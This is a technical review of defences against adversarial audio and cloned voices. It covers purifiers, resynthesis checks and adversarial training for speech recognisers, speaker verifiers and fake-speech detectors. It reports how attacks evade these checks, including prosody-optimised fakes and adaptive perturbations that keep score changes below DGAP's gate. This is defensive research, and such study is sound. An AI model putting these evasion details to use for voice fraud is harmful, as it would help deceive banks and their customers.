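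Someone using a cloned voice does not need this attack either. The opening words of a synthetic sentence sound the same with or without the rest of the sentence, and a cut in the middle of a word affects genuine and fake speech alike. There is no obvious reason for the two transcripts of a clear clone to differ more than those of a real caller.

Another variant sends the recording to several recognisers and flags it if their transcripts differ, because a perturbation computed against one recogniser may not work on the others. Attacks that transfer between recognisers weaken this check but don't always defeat it. Wu and Rajan's attack worked on DeepSpeech, on an open-source recogniser called Sphinx and on Google's commercial service, but an attack that doesn't target a particular phrase can still produce different wrong words in each transcript, which the check would flag. With a cloned voice,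 the transcripts should differ little. If they all read "transfer five hundred pounds", the match confirms the words but not the speaker's identity.

### Adversarial speech from a generative model

The closest available measurement comes from *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023), which attacked speech recognisers without adding noise. Its generative model takes a recording and its text and generates the same words in the same voice, but with different prosody (pitch, rhythm and timing). A neural vocoder produces the waveform, as in TTS.

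The attack searches for prosody that makes a recogniser transcribe speech incorrectly. A genetic algorithm first varies the number of prosody controls and their values. A second stage then estimates which small adjustments bring the transcript closer to the attacker's phrase. The search score accounts for pronunciation because it is easier to make a recogniser output a phrase that sounds like the original. On average across five recognisers, the attack produced the exact target phrase in 84.9 per cent of attempts. People still heard the original words and rated the recordings nearly as natural as real speech (3.58 against 3.77 on a five-point scale).

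Yu and colleagues then ran the temporal dependency check on 100 of these recordings and on 100 conventional adversarial examples they made from the same source recordings, with the same target phrases. The check reached an AUC of 0.92 on the conventional examples, close to the figure from 2018, and 0.534 on the prosody-based examples. With samples of this size, chance moves an AUC by about 0.04, so 0.534 is indistinguishable from guessing.

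This result counts against claim A. The source recordings and target phrases were the same, so the difference comes from how the attacker produced the audio. The check failed when a generative model produced it, even though the recogniser transcribed the wrong words. In ordinary voice cloning the recogniser transcribes the right words, and a test of transcript stability seems unlikely to do better there. However, the result covers only temporal dependency, and WaveGuard's transforms might have disturbed some of these recordings more.

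A second test in the paper used a fake-speech detector trained on ASVspoof data. The detector classified 113 of 120 prosody-based recordings (94.2 per cent) as bona fide. The two tests used different recordings, with the 100 in the first targeting speech recognisers and the 120 in the second targeting speaker recognisers. The results therefore do not show whether the same generated speech would get past both kinds of defence.

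Both sets also differed from ordinary voice cloning. An optimiser had searched for their prosody, whereas an ordinary clone's prosody comes straight from the generator. An ordinary clone resembles the victim to both people and machines, but the recordings in the second test sounded to people like the original speaker. Only the speaker recogniser identified them as the victim, whose voice the attacker did not have. The researchers had adjusted the sampling rate and frequency of their recordings to suit the detector, so the figure of 113 would be more informative beside the detector's results on standard ASVspoof fakes after the same processing.

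### Comparing speaker scores before and after resynthesis

Checking whether a transcript is stable doesn't test the speaker's voice. Checking whether the speaker verifier's score is stable is a more promising candidate for claim A, because a cloned voice has to get past the verifier.

In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (Wu, Hsu and colleagues, 2021), the verifier first gives the recording a similarity score, s. A neural vocoder then rebuilds the waveform from the recording's mel spectrogram, and the verifier scores the rebuilt version, which gives s′. The detector flags the recording if |s − s′| exceeds a threshold. The operator sets this threshold without knowledge of any attack, by picking a tolerable false alarm rate and running the procedure on genuine speech. For a 5 per cent rate, the threshold is the difference that 5 per cent of genuine recordings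 exceed.

The AUC was between 96.5 and 99.9 per cent, depending on how large a perturbation the attacker could add. With a mid-range limit of 10 units of change per sample, the detector caught 97.3 per cent of perturbed recordings at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, and 88.6 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Resynthesis was far less useful for repairing the audio. At the same limit, it reduced the verifier's equal error rate from 90.6 to 52.2 per cent, which is still no better than chance.

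Wu, Hsu and colleagues attribute the result to the vocoder's training on genuine speech, which lets it reproduce such speech with little distortion. With no attack, the vocoder raised the verifier's equal error rate only from 2.88 to 3.39 per cent. When it rebuilds a perturbed recording, it brings the audio closer to the unperturbed speech, which shifts the score. The Griffin-Lim algorithm, an older method that estimates phase without learning from speech data, changed the scores of genuine recordings more and separated genuine from perturbed recordings less well.

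Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, used the same test with neural audio codecs, which compress speech into a short series of codes and decode it again. The best of the 15 versions they compared, a version of Descript Audio Codec, caught 99.0 per cent of perturbed recordings at a 5 per cent false alarm rate, while a version of EnCodec at a very low data rate caught only 48.5 per cent. This type of detector works only if resynthesis barely changes the scores of genuine speech, and with EnCodec the score differences for genuine and perturbed speech overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them.

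With the best codec, the difference between speaker scores before and after resynthesis was close to zero for genuine speech and clustered around 0.3 for perturbed speech. Suppose a bank flags calls where this difference exceeds 0.1. If an impostor speaks in their own voice with a perturbation added, and scores 0.70 before resynthesis and 0.40 after, the detector flags the call. The score falls because resynthesis weakens the perturbation that was hiding the impostor's own voice.

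A TTS clone that scores 0.70 contains no other speaker's voice for resynthesis to reveal. The detector would flag the clone only if resynthesis moved its score below 0.60 or above 0.80, and it is unclear what would cause such a shift. Voice conversion starts with another speaker's recording, but passing the converted audio through a vocoder doesn't restore the original voice. The clone was also produced by a vocoder or codec, so another tool of the same type may well reproduce it faithfully.

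However, a vocoder trained only on genuine speech could distort a fake that has unusual artefacts more than it distorts a real voice, just as it distorts a perturbation. Score differences would then carry some information about whether a voice is synthetic. Both arguments are plausible, and the results from Wu, Hsu and colleagues and from Chen, Du and colleagues can't decide between them because they cover only genuine voices and perturbed versions of those voices.

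### Learning how genuine scores behave

In *FraudWhistler*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced the single resynthesis with a set of distortions. They first compared 15 techniques by how much more each one changed the speaker score of perturbed speech than that of ordinary speech, on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Added noise produced the largest difference, 0.68, compared with 0.17 for LPC, one of the two strongest transforms in WaveGuard. LPC also increased the computing time more than sixteenfold, and Griffin-Lim reconstruction increased it almost three-hundredfold, so the researchers excluded both.

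FraudWhistler uses six distortions: noise, reverberation, quantisation, compression, the removal of short stretches of time, and the removal of narrow frequency bands. It applies noise and quantisation at more than one strength. For each distorted version of a recording, it measures how far the speaker score moved, and it adds summary figures such as the average, range and variance of these movements. A one-class classifier, trained only on genuine speech (700 recordings), then flags any pattern outside the range it learned.

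The headline accuracy on adversarial examples averaged 98.7 per cent, but that includes every attack that failed, even those the speaker recogniser would have rejected without the detector. The detector itself caught 87.8 per cent of attacks on speaker verification, and 86.2 and 94.0 per cent on two tasks that involve picking a speaker from a list. It passed between 92.7 and 94.3 per cent of genuine recordings, so a bank could expect to flag about one honest caller in sixteen. In the verification test, WaveGuard caught 80.6 per cent of attacks and temporal dependency caught 43.6 per cent.

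Of the detectors discussed here, FraudWhistler has the clearest way to catch an unperturbed fake. WaveGuard and the resynthesis methods flag audio only when the output changes too much. FraudWhistler's one-class classifier can also flag audio when the output changes too little or in an unusual pattern. If noise and echo moved a clone's score less than they move the scores of real voices, the clone could fall outside the normal range. For this to work, clones' response to distortion would have to differ from that of genuine speech by more than genuine speakers differ from one another. Wang, Xu and colleagues give no evidence on whether it does, because every attack in their evaluation was a person's speech with a perturbation added.

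The result for adaptive attackers also depends on human listeners. An attacker who knew the six distortions could succeed about 75 per cent of the time, but only with a perturbation loud enough for people to notice. The researchers asked 31 volunteers to pick out the adversarial recordings. As the perturbation grew, the volunteers improved and the detector got worse, until both scored 84 per cent. This is the paper's "worst case", and it assumes that a person will catch what the detector misses. That assumption fails against voice cloning, because a good clone sounds like the customer to a human listener.

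### Commands that the assistant understands

The attack on Amazon Alexa by He and colleagues is an almost pure example of an attack that succeeds while the recogniser works correctly. Their software joined recorded diphones, which are fragments that run from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next. They tried nine commands, including "ask my bank to make a payment" and "ask Chevrolet to unlock my car", each with 20 voices.

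Alexa understood 169 of the 180 commands. It made mistakes in individual words but usually identified the intended command anyway. It also compares the voice with the profiles of authorised users and reports its confidence as 0, 100, 200 or 300. For 19 of the 20 voices, the spliced commands received 300. Commands in the voice of a different person of the same sex mostly received 100 or less, so the voice match distinguished between people to some extent, but it did not distinguish a person from spliced recordings of that person. Thirty seconds of recorded speech was enough for half of the commands to succeed, and four minutes was enough for 80 per cent.

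The set-up favoured the attacker in some respects. The researchers enrolled the 20 users with TTS voices to avoid handling real people's biometric data, and they routed the audio to Alexa inside a computer instead of playing it through a loudspeaker in a room. The attack commands were spliced from real speech, so the results are not evidence about neural clones in particular. Amazon also does not present the voice match as biometric authentication.

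Even so, the experiment shows the difficulty a transcript check would face. If WaveGuard screened Alexa's input, it could stop one of these commands only if a mild transform changed Alexa's transcript. That might happen to a roughly spliced "bananas", but it would be less likely for the commands that Alexa transcribed without trouble, which are the ones that work best for the attacker.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, played neural clones of ten volunteers' voices through a loudspeaker. Every cloning method they tried got past SpeechBrain, an open-source speaker verifier. Voice conversion and "instant" cloning, which works from one short sample, never woke Apple's Siri or Samsung's Bixby. Even the best method, which needs more than 20 samples of the victim's speech, failed on them at least half the time. Alexa wakes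 for anyone who says its name and verifies the speaker only for certain private operations, such as purchases.

Wang, Yan and colleagues suggest that Siri and Bixby do better because they verify the speaker on a fixed phrase, and so learn how the owner says that phrase as well as how the owner's voice sounds. If so, the clones failed because they didn't reproduce details of the owner's speaking style. WaveGuard and temporal dependency discard those details when they convert a recording to text.

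## Purifying audio before a fake-speech detector hears it

A purifier placed before a fake-speech detector could support claim B by removing a perturbation that hides a fake, but it must also meet claim C by doing no harm on ordinary recordings. The strongest purifiers for speech recognition use diffusion models, and the way these models remove perturbations puts the two claims in conflict.

### Adding noise and removing it

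A diffusion model is a generator that works by undoing noise. During training, a neural network receives clean examples with random noise mixed in and learns to estimate that noise. It can then generate new audio by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. A purifier runs only the last part of this process. It starts with the incoming recording x and mixes in some noise n:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · n

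The level t sets the strength of the purification. At low levels, aₜ is close to 1 and xₜ is nearly the original recording. As t increases, aₜ falls towards 0 and xₜ becomes mostly noise.

The purifier then works back from level t to level 0. At each step the network produces an estimate n̂ of the noise still present, and the purifier subtracts part of it:

xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − bₜ · n̂ / √(1 − aₜ)) / √(1 − bₜ) + sₜ · z

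Here bₜ is the amount of noise assigned to step t, and aₜ is the product (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…(1 − bₜ). The last term adds a little fresh noise, so two runs on the same recording give slightly different results.

Suppose samples range from −1 to 1 and an attacker has changed none of them by more than 0.005. At a level where aₜ is 0.99, the formula shrinks the perturbation by only half a per cent, but the added noise has a typical size of 0.1, twenty times the perturbation's maximum. The network cannot recover anything so faint, so it fills in fine detail typical of its training data. Louder features such as vowels survive.

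*WavePurifier* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses this trade-off. If a perturbed recording and its original receive the same noise, the difference between them shrinks to √aₜ times the perturbation, so more noise brings the two closer together. But more noise also loosens the limit on how far the purified output can stray from the original speech, because the network has more to fill in.

This calculation applies to any difference in the audio, whether or not it is an attack. Fake speech also differs from natural speech in fine detail, and purification shrinks those differences by the same factor and hides them in the same noise. A purifier can satisfy both claims only if some noise level removes the perturbation but leaves enough traces of synthesis to detect. That is plausible, since a perturbation is easily disrupted and a vocoder leaves traces throughout the recording, but the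 formula does not guarantee it.

### Purifiers that protect words

AudioPure, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, purifies the waveform of spoken commands directly. Its diffusion model, DiffWave, generates speech in 200 steps, but AudioPure uses only three of them by default. The main test was to recognise the ten spoken digits. Without a defence, the classifier recognised every clean digit but only about 1 per cent of strongly attacked ones. With AudioPure, it recognised 97 per cent of clean digits and about 84 per cent of attacked ones when the attacker knew the defence.

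The best number of purification steps depended on the size of the perturbation, which a defender does not know in advance. Against a short attack with the standard perturbation, accuracy fell from 94 per cent with one step to 67 per cent with ten, because too much noise erases the digit along with the perturbation. With a perturbation eight times as large, one step left accuracy at zero, and five steps gave the best result, 69 per cent. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor*, which compares purifiers for speaker verification, ran AudioPure with a single step to limit the damage to the speech.

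WavePurifier handles whole sentences. It converts a recording to a spectrogram, sets the phase aside and cuts the spectrogram into squares. It then purifies each square with an image diffusion model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on clean speech. It does this three times per square and keeps a different frequency band from each result. The general setting uses 56 diffusion steps for the band below 2 kHz and 40 for each of the two bands above. Finally, WavePurifier restores the original phase and applies conventional noise reduction.

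Guo and colleagues chose the bands because a speech recogniser depends mainly on low-frequency formants, the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. They chose the step counts by searching for the lowest character error rate against the correct transcript, with a small bonus for moving away from the attacker's phrase. On 300 adversarial examples from three attacks, WavePurifier brought the character error rate below 0.25 in 98 to 100 per cent of cases. Older transformations and noise reduction methods did so in 64 per cent at most.

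Guo and colleagues tested WavePurifier only on transcripts, a measure that would give a perfect score to a purifier that kept a fake's words but erased every trace of synthesis. WavePurifier's effect on those traces therefore has to be inferred from its design. It probably spares some of them, because it keeps the input's phase, which can contain evidence of a vocoder, and alters high frequencies less than low ones. The final noise reduction could remove more, since it acts on the background, where Salvi and colleagues found the strongest evidence of spoofing.

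### Purifiers that protect the voice

Purifiers for speaker verification have to preserve the voice as well as the words, so they might keep more of what a detector needs. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Bai, Zhang and Li, 2023) presents DAP, a purifier that uses the DiffWave design and is trained partly on perturbed speech. In 1,000 trials, an attack raised the verifier's EER from 0.8 to 91.7 per cent, and DAP reduced it to 3.3 per cent. On speech without an attack, DAP raised the EER to 2.5 per cent. A version trained for longer had a lower EER on speech without an attack (1.3 per cent) but a higher one under attack (7.1 per cent).

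Adding noise without running the learned reverse process did almost as well as using both. At one noise setting, the EER was 3.7 per cent with an attack and 2.3 per cent without, so the noise appears to provide much of the protection. The reverse process mainly improves the sound. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence.

MDD (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces more of the recording. A speech recogniser first transcribes it. MDD then masks 10 per cent of the mel spectrogram, adds noise, and uses a diffusion model, guided by the transcript, to restore the spectrogram. The HiFi-GAN vocoder generates the waveform. MDD reduced the verifier's equal error rate from 73.2 to 18.0 per cent under attack, but raised it from 1.4 to 4.0 per cent when there was no attack.

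Bai, Chen and colleagues also retrained DAP and three neural codecs under the same conditions as MDD. The codecs raised the EER on ordinary speech to between 33 and 51 per cent. DAP raised it to 31 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent or less in its original test. A purifier's effect on ordinary speech therefore depends heavily on how it was trained. A result for one version may not apply to another with the same name.

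MDD therefore resembles a TTS system, except that it also works from most of the original spectrogram. Its output comes from a vocoder. A speaker verifier can mostly tolerate this because the voice remains recognisable, but a fake-speech detector could reasonably classify the output as synthetic even when the input came from a genuine customer.

### Genuine speech that acquires traces of synthesis

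Developers often train detectors to classify genuine speech as fake once it has passed through a vocoder or neural codec. *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created* (2022) proposes passing genuine recordings through vocoders and labelling the results as spoofed, which takes far fewer resources than running full TTS systems. The LibriSeVoc dataset, from *AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts* (2023), contains 13,201 genuine recordings and 79,206 versions from six vocoders, all labelled fake. Chen, Du and colleagues made training data the same way with 31 neural codecs in *CodecFake+* (2025).

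One of the six vocoders in LibriSeVoc is DiffWave, the model inside AudioPure. A detector trained on this collection learns to associate DiffWave's output with fakes. AudioPure passes every caller's voice through DiffWave, so the detector might mistake genuine callers for fakes. However, AudioPure makes only small changes to an existing waveform, whereas the DiffWave recordings in LibriSeVoc are complete waveforms built from spectrograms. The traces AudioPure leaves may be too faint to affect the detector, but this would have to be measured.

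Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026) measured this for codecs in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*. They tested detectors twice on the same fakes from six recent TTS systems, first alongside untouched genuine recordings and then alongside genuine recordings that a codec had compressed and decoded. The EER rose from 33.1 to 45.3 per cent for a detector trained on ASVspoof 5, and from 10.7 to 22.1 per cent for one of the same design trained on their own collection. As only the genuine recordings changed, codec processing must have made genuine speech look more like the fakes.

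The size of the effect depended on which codecs had produced the fakes in the training data. The second detector was trained on fakes made with EnCodec, Mimi and Descript Audio Codec. Genuine speech passed through these codecs gave EERs of 24.5, 31.0 and 17.8 per cent respectively. Genuine speech passed through XCodec2, which was absent from training, gave 10.9 per cent, about the same as untouched speech. A purifier built from a component absent from the detector's training data could therefore pass claim C at first, then cause false alarms once the developers retrain the detector on fakes made with that component.

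Retraining can also correct the problem. When Xiao and colleagues added genuine speech passed through EnCodec to the training data and labelled it bona fide, the EER on such speech fell from 24.5 to 6.6 per cent. Doing the same with Mimi, however, raised the EER for a TTS system that uses Mimi from 7.5 to 14.3 per cent, presumably because the detector had relied on Mimi's traces to catch that system. *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that training on diffusion-reconstructed versions of both real and fake speech improved detection on every test set, so a detector can learn from this kind of processed audio.

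In *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection*, Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) encoded only the genuine recordings in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. Recent detectors became markedly less accurate with every codec except Descript's. Cuccovillo and colleagues argue that most detectors respond to traces of the stage that generates the waveform, and only weakly to anything unnatural in the speech itself. They warn that someone could easily make a genuine recording look fake by encoding it.

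If detectors treat a vocoder's traces as a sign of fake speech, a purifier that ends in a vocoder would add that sign to every call, including genuine ones. Fakes would still score as suspicious, so a test on fakes alone would find no harm. The harm would appear only as a higher false alarm rate on genuine callers.

A deployed purifier processes both real and fake recordings. In *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026) likewise passed both kinds through seven codecs. They were studying ordinary compression, but their experiment also tests claim C for codecs used as purifiers. On ASVspoof 2019, the EER of the detector AASIST rose from 0.8 per cent without a codec to an average of 7.5 per cent with one. The EER varied widely by codec, from 1.6 per cent with Descript's codec to 18.2 per cent with WavTokenizer.

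Abdullah and colleagues also tested three detectors that had been trained to treat codec-processed speech as fake. When codecs were applied to the same recordings, the detectors' average EERs were between 17.6 and 30.2 per cent. In the worst case, the EER without a codec had been 0.15 per cent. Because the codecs altered both fake and genuine speech, these figures reflect both traces lost from the fakes and traces added to genuine speech, and the EER cannot separate the two effects.

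Processing can sometimes improve a detector's accuracy. On FakeOrReal, AASIST's EER was 44.1 per cent without a codec and averaged 24.1 per cent with one. A detector close to chance has little accuracy to lose, so a test of claim C is informative only on fakes the detector can already recognise.

### Three detectors, three attacks and ten defences

Kayhan and Yan tested claims B and C together, using three detectors with published weights. AASIST and RawGAT-ST use graph networks to relate evidence across time and frequency. Res-TSSDNet classifies the waveform without computing a spectrum. The 600 correctly classified fakes and 600 genuine recordings came from ASVspoof 2019.

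The attacker had full access to each detector and tried to make it accept the fakes. The ℓ∞ attack could change each sample by at most 0.005, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ℓ2 attack limited the perturbation's total size, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared samples. The third attack used Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the detector. Each attack succeeded with 94 or 95 per cent of the fakes when AASIST had no defence.

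Of the nine existing defences, five were simple transformations: quantisation, downsampling, linear predictive coding (LPC), and two filters. Two added random noise, and one of these averaged the detector's scores over many noisy copies. The last two, WavePurifier and DiffPure, were diffusion purifiers. DiffPure comes from image recognition and purifies the whole spectrogram at a single strength.

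Their own method, detection-guided adaptive purification (DGAP), purifies strongly only when it finds signs of a perturbation. The detector first gives the recording x a score s(x), where a higher score means more like bona fide speech. DGAP then purifies the recording lightly to get x′ and computes

g = s(x) − s(x′)

If g exceeds a threshold, DGAP purifies x at a higher level and sends the result to the detector. Otherwise, it keeps the detector's result for the original recording. The threshold is the average of g over unperturbed recordings plus a multiple of its standard deviation. This test resembles the resynthesis check for speaker verifiers, but uses the detector's score instead of the similarity score.

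For example, a perturbed fake might score 3 at first and −1 after light purification, a gap of 4. If the threshold is 1, DGAP purifies it strongly. An ordinary fake might score −4 and then −3.9. Its gap of −0.1 is below the threshold, so it reaches the detector unchanged.

The results for AASIST, as equal error rates in per cent, include some of the largest contrasts between defences:

| Defence | Unperturbed audio | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | Carlini and Wagner attack |
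|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 61.92 | 49.42 | 46.50 |
| Quantisation | 4.08 | 4.08 | 5.42 | 7.00 |
| Linear predictive coding | 2.75 | 48.92 | 34.33 | 29.25 |
| WavePurifier, with the retrained model | 3.83 | 12.08 | 10.00 | 5.67 |
| DGAP | 1.83 | 4.25 | 5.00 | 2.08 |

These results support claim B for some defences. Under the ℓ∞ attack, AASIST generally scored fakes as more genuine than real speech, and quantisation reduced the EER to 4.08 per cent. Quantisation doesn't require a model of real or fake speech, and it can disrupt a perturbation regardless of which model the attacker computed it against.

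### The cost on ordinary recordings

All nine existing defences raised the EER on unperturbed audio for all three detectors. For AASIST, the increase ranged from under one percentage point with a low-pass filter to 13 points with averaging over noisy copies. DGAP raised the EER by less than a point for each detector. With 600 recordings in each class, AASIST's EER of 1.17 per cent without a defence corresponds to seven errors per class. Its EER was 1.83 per cent with DGAP, or eleven errors per class, and 3.83 per cent with WavePurifier, or twenty-three.

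The choice of fakes makes the defences look somewhat worse on this measure. The test used only fakes that AASIST had already classified correctly, so a defence could lose detections but had almost no chance to gain any by exposing fakes that AASIST normally misses. This selection probably does not explain all the lost detections, because Abdullah and colleagues found increases in error with every codec on the complete ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set of almost 72,000 recordings.

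In a further experiment, stronger purification made AASIST less accurate. The best single setting for AASIST on separate development recordings was level 160 out of 1,000. When Kayhan and Yan raised it to 280 for every recording, the EER rose from 1.9 to 6.3 per cent on unperturbed audio. It also rose under the ℓ∞ attack, from 20.8 to 24.4 per cent, even though stronger purification removes more of the perturbation. The EER depends on how well the detector separates fakes from genuine recordings, and the purifier had altered both.

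With the gate, level 280 gave 2.3 per cent on unperturbed audio and 9.3 per cent under attack. Much of DGAP's advantage therefore comes from not purifying genuine speech. Kayhan and Yan attribute the damage from strong purification to lost traces of synthesis. That is probably part of the explanation, but the EER would also rise if purification made genuine speech look synthetic. They do not report false alarms and missed fakes separately, so the contribution of each is unknown.

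### Rankings that do not carry over

Linear predictive coding (LPC) was one of the two strongest transforms in WaveGuard, but it did little to protect AASIST, whose equal error rate (EER) was still 48.92 per cent under the ℓ∞ attack. Quantisation was the best existing defence for AASIST, although an adaptive attacker defeated it easily in the WaveGuard experiments.

WaveGuard uses LPC to check whether a transcript is stable, whereas Kayhan and Yan used it to preprocess audio for the detector. Preprocessing works only if the detector classifies the transformed audio correctly. AASIST's EER on unperturbed audio was only 2.75 per cent after LPC, so LPC preserved most of the evidence AASIST uses. It evidently preserved much of the perturbation too, perhaps because the perturbation affected the same properties of the signal.

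WavePurifier's frequency bands did not transfer well to fake-speech detection either. They reduced transcription errors in the original tests, but here WavePurifier was slightly worse overall than DiffPure for AASIST and RawGAT-ST, and slightly better for Res-TSSDNet. Guo and colleagues chose the bands to suit speech recognition, and a fake-speech detector may depend on different frequencies.

Results for one detector did not predict results for another. With Res-TSSDNet, quantisation raised the EER from 2.17 to 8.33 per cent on unperturbed audio and from 38.5 to 54.3 per cent under the Carlini and Wagner attack. With RawGAT-ST, four of the defences gave worse results under that attack than no defence. DGAP had the best overall result for all three detectors, but with Res-TSSDNet its EERs under attack were still between 15.7 and 21.4 per cent. A supplier's AASIST figures alone therefore do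 not show that a purifier will work with a customer's detector.

None of these results supports claim A. DGAP's gate is designed to treat unperturbed fakes as benign, so if the detector misses one, the gate normally leaves that decision unchanged.

### A retrained purifier and fakes from 2019

DGAP, DiffPure and WavePurifier all ran on a diffusion model that Kayhan and Yan had trained on real and fake speech, so their results show that a method can transfer after retraining. The nine defences did not include AudioPure, or WavePurifier with its original model of clean speech.

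A company that already runs one of these purifiers for its speech recogniser would be using the original model, which might remove the traces that reveal a fake or add its own traces to genuine callers' speech. Either would weaken the detector, but the remedies differ, so a test should record scores for real and fake recordings separately. The simple transformations have no learned model to retrain, so results for quantisation apply more directly to an existing installation, provided it uses the same settings and passes the transformed audio to the detector.

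Another limit is that ASVspoof 2019 predates TTS systems that combine language models with neural codecs. Abdullah and colleagues tested AASIST on fakes from such systems, with no perturbation or purifier, and found EERs of 42.2 and 37.7 per cent on two collections. Even a perfect defence under claim B would only restore AASIST to those error rates on these fakes.

The three detectors trained on codec-processed speech did best on those newer fakes, and the strongest had EERs below 4 per cent on both collections. These three also lost the most accuracy when genuine and fake speech passed through codecs. The small losses that Kayhan and Yan reported on unperturbed audio may therefore be a poor guide to how a purifier would affect a modern detector, especially if the purifier rebuilds speech with a codec or vocoder. DGAP would reduce the risk by leaving most genuine recordings unchanged, as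 long as light purification did not change their scores enough to trigger the gate.

### Attackers who know the defence, and the time it takes

Kayhan and Yan also ran an adaptive version of the ℓ∞ attack, in which the attacker computed the perturbation with the defence in place. They tested two of the three detectors on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings. With no defence, AASIST's EER under attack was 64.17 per cent. Quantisation reduced it the most, to 16.67 per cent, compared with 25.00 per cent for DGAP and 26.67 per cent for DiffPure. On unperturbed audio, DGAP added no errors in this smaller sample, whereas quantisation raised the EER to 3.33 per cent.

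The attacker succeeded mainly by getting past the gate. With AASIST as the detector, the share of perturbed fakes that DGAP flagged fell from 93.0 to 33.3 per cent, because the attacker could keep the change in score just below the threshold. The unflagged fakes reached the detector without strong purification. Kayhan and Yan suggest making the gate harder to predict by varying the level of light purification at random or testing several levels.

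For RawGAT-ST, DGAP had the lowest EER under the adaptive attack, at 13.33 per cent. DiffPure and a band-pass filter both had 14.17 per cent, a difference of one recording in 120. The attack used only 20 steps, whereas Wu, Wang and colleagues found that attacks on AudioPure kept improving until about 70. They also computed exact gradients through the purifier, while Kayhan and Yan used an approximation to save computing time. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a more persistent attacker might well do better against DGAP.

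Diffusion purifiers can be slow, which limits where they can be used. On one professional graphics card, DGAP with AASIST took an average of 8.2 seconds for an unperturbed recording and 45.5 seconds for a perturbed one. Without DGAP, scoring a recording takes a small fraction of a second. WavePurifier was faster in its original tests, partly because it used far fewer steps. It purified five seconds of speech in 0.6 seconds on a server with eight graphics cards and in 8.9 seconds on an older desktop computer.

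An eight-second delay may be acceptable when a bank reviews a recorded call before releasing a large payment, but it is too long for a voice assistant that has to check a command before acting on it. Quantisation adds almost no delay, but it more than tripled AASIST's error rate on ordinary recordings.

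## Retraining fake-speech detectors with adversarial defence methods

Adversarial training, another standard defence for speech recognisers, changes the model itself, whereas a purifier changes the audio. Developers attack the model throughout training so that it learns to give the right output anyway. The resulting weights are specific to that model, so a company with an adversarially trained recogniser can't transfer them to a fake-speech detector. It can only train the detector with the same method.

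A retrained detector might catch more perturbed fakes, which is claim B. It might also catch more unperturbed fakes from TTS and voice conversion systems that were not in its training data. This second result would be the best evidence that work on adversarial audio also helps against ordinary spoofing, but several of the main experiments did not measure it.

### Training against the worst perturbation

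Adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + d; θ), y) ]

Here f is the model, x is a training recording, y is the correct output, L is the loss and E is the average over the training data. The inner problem is to find the perturbation d, no larger than ε, that increases the loss the most. The outer problem is to adjust the model's weights to minimise the average loss under these perturbations. Developers alternate between the two.

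They usually solve the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

d ← clip(d + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

Each step moves every value in d by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then limits each value to between −ε and ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε.

The label y is a transcript for a recogniser and either "bona fide" or "spoofed" for a detector. For a detector, L is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. The procedure is otherwise the same, but it relies on x + d still containing the evidence for y. People can still hear the words after a faint perturbation, but traces of synthesis can be as faint as the perturbation itself, so d may erase the evidence the detector needs.

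Suppose a detector relies on a faint vocoder tone and on unnatural pitch movement. A small perturbation can cancel the tone but not correct the pitch, so adversarial training makes the detector rely more on pitch. The detector should then do better on a new generator that leaves no tone but gets pitch wrong, and worse on one that has natural pitch but leaves a faint tone. Adversarial training could therefore improve or worsen detection of new generators, so a tester has to measure that as well as robustness to perturbations.

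### The first attacks and defences

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, were the first to study adversarial attacks on fake-speech detectors. They perturbed the spectrograms of ASVspoof 2019 recordings and rebuilt the audio with its original phase. Projected gradient descent (PGD) raised the equal error rate (EER) of their best detector from 3.9 to 93.1 per cent. Five listeners tried to tell which of two recordings, one original and one perturbed, matched a reference. They were right 48.4 per cent of the time, close to chance.

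The first defences followed within months. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested smoothing, which replaces each value in the spectrogram with the median or mean of its neighbours, and adversarial training with PGD. An attack cut the accuracy of one detector, SENet, from 99.97 to 48.32 per cent. A median filter raised it to 82.00 per cent and adversarial training to 92.40 per cent. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed audio only slightly, to 99.75 per cent, but the test fakes came from the same kinds of TTS and voice conversion systems as the training fakes.

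In a more varied test, retraining caused a larger rise in errors on unperturbed audio. Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, combined three collections with fakes from more than 100 generation methods. They retrained a detector called LCNN on three types of attack, giving more weight to whichever type it was handling worst and using unperturbed audio for a share of the training. When the attacker had full access to the detector, retraining reduced the average EER from 78.7 to 12.5 per cent. On unperturbed audio, the EER rose from 2.3 to 8.8 per cent.

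Whether retraining helps overall depends on what share of fakes carry a perturbation. If the EERs are roughly the shares of fakes that get through, retraining stops about 66 more of every 100 perturbed fakes but lets through between six and seven more of every 100 ordinary ones. In that case, it reduces the total number of fakes that get through only if more than about 9 per cent are perturbed.

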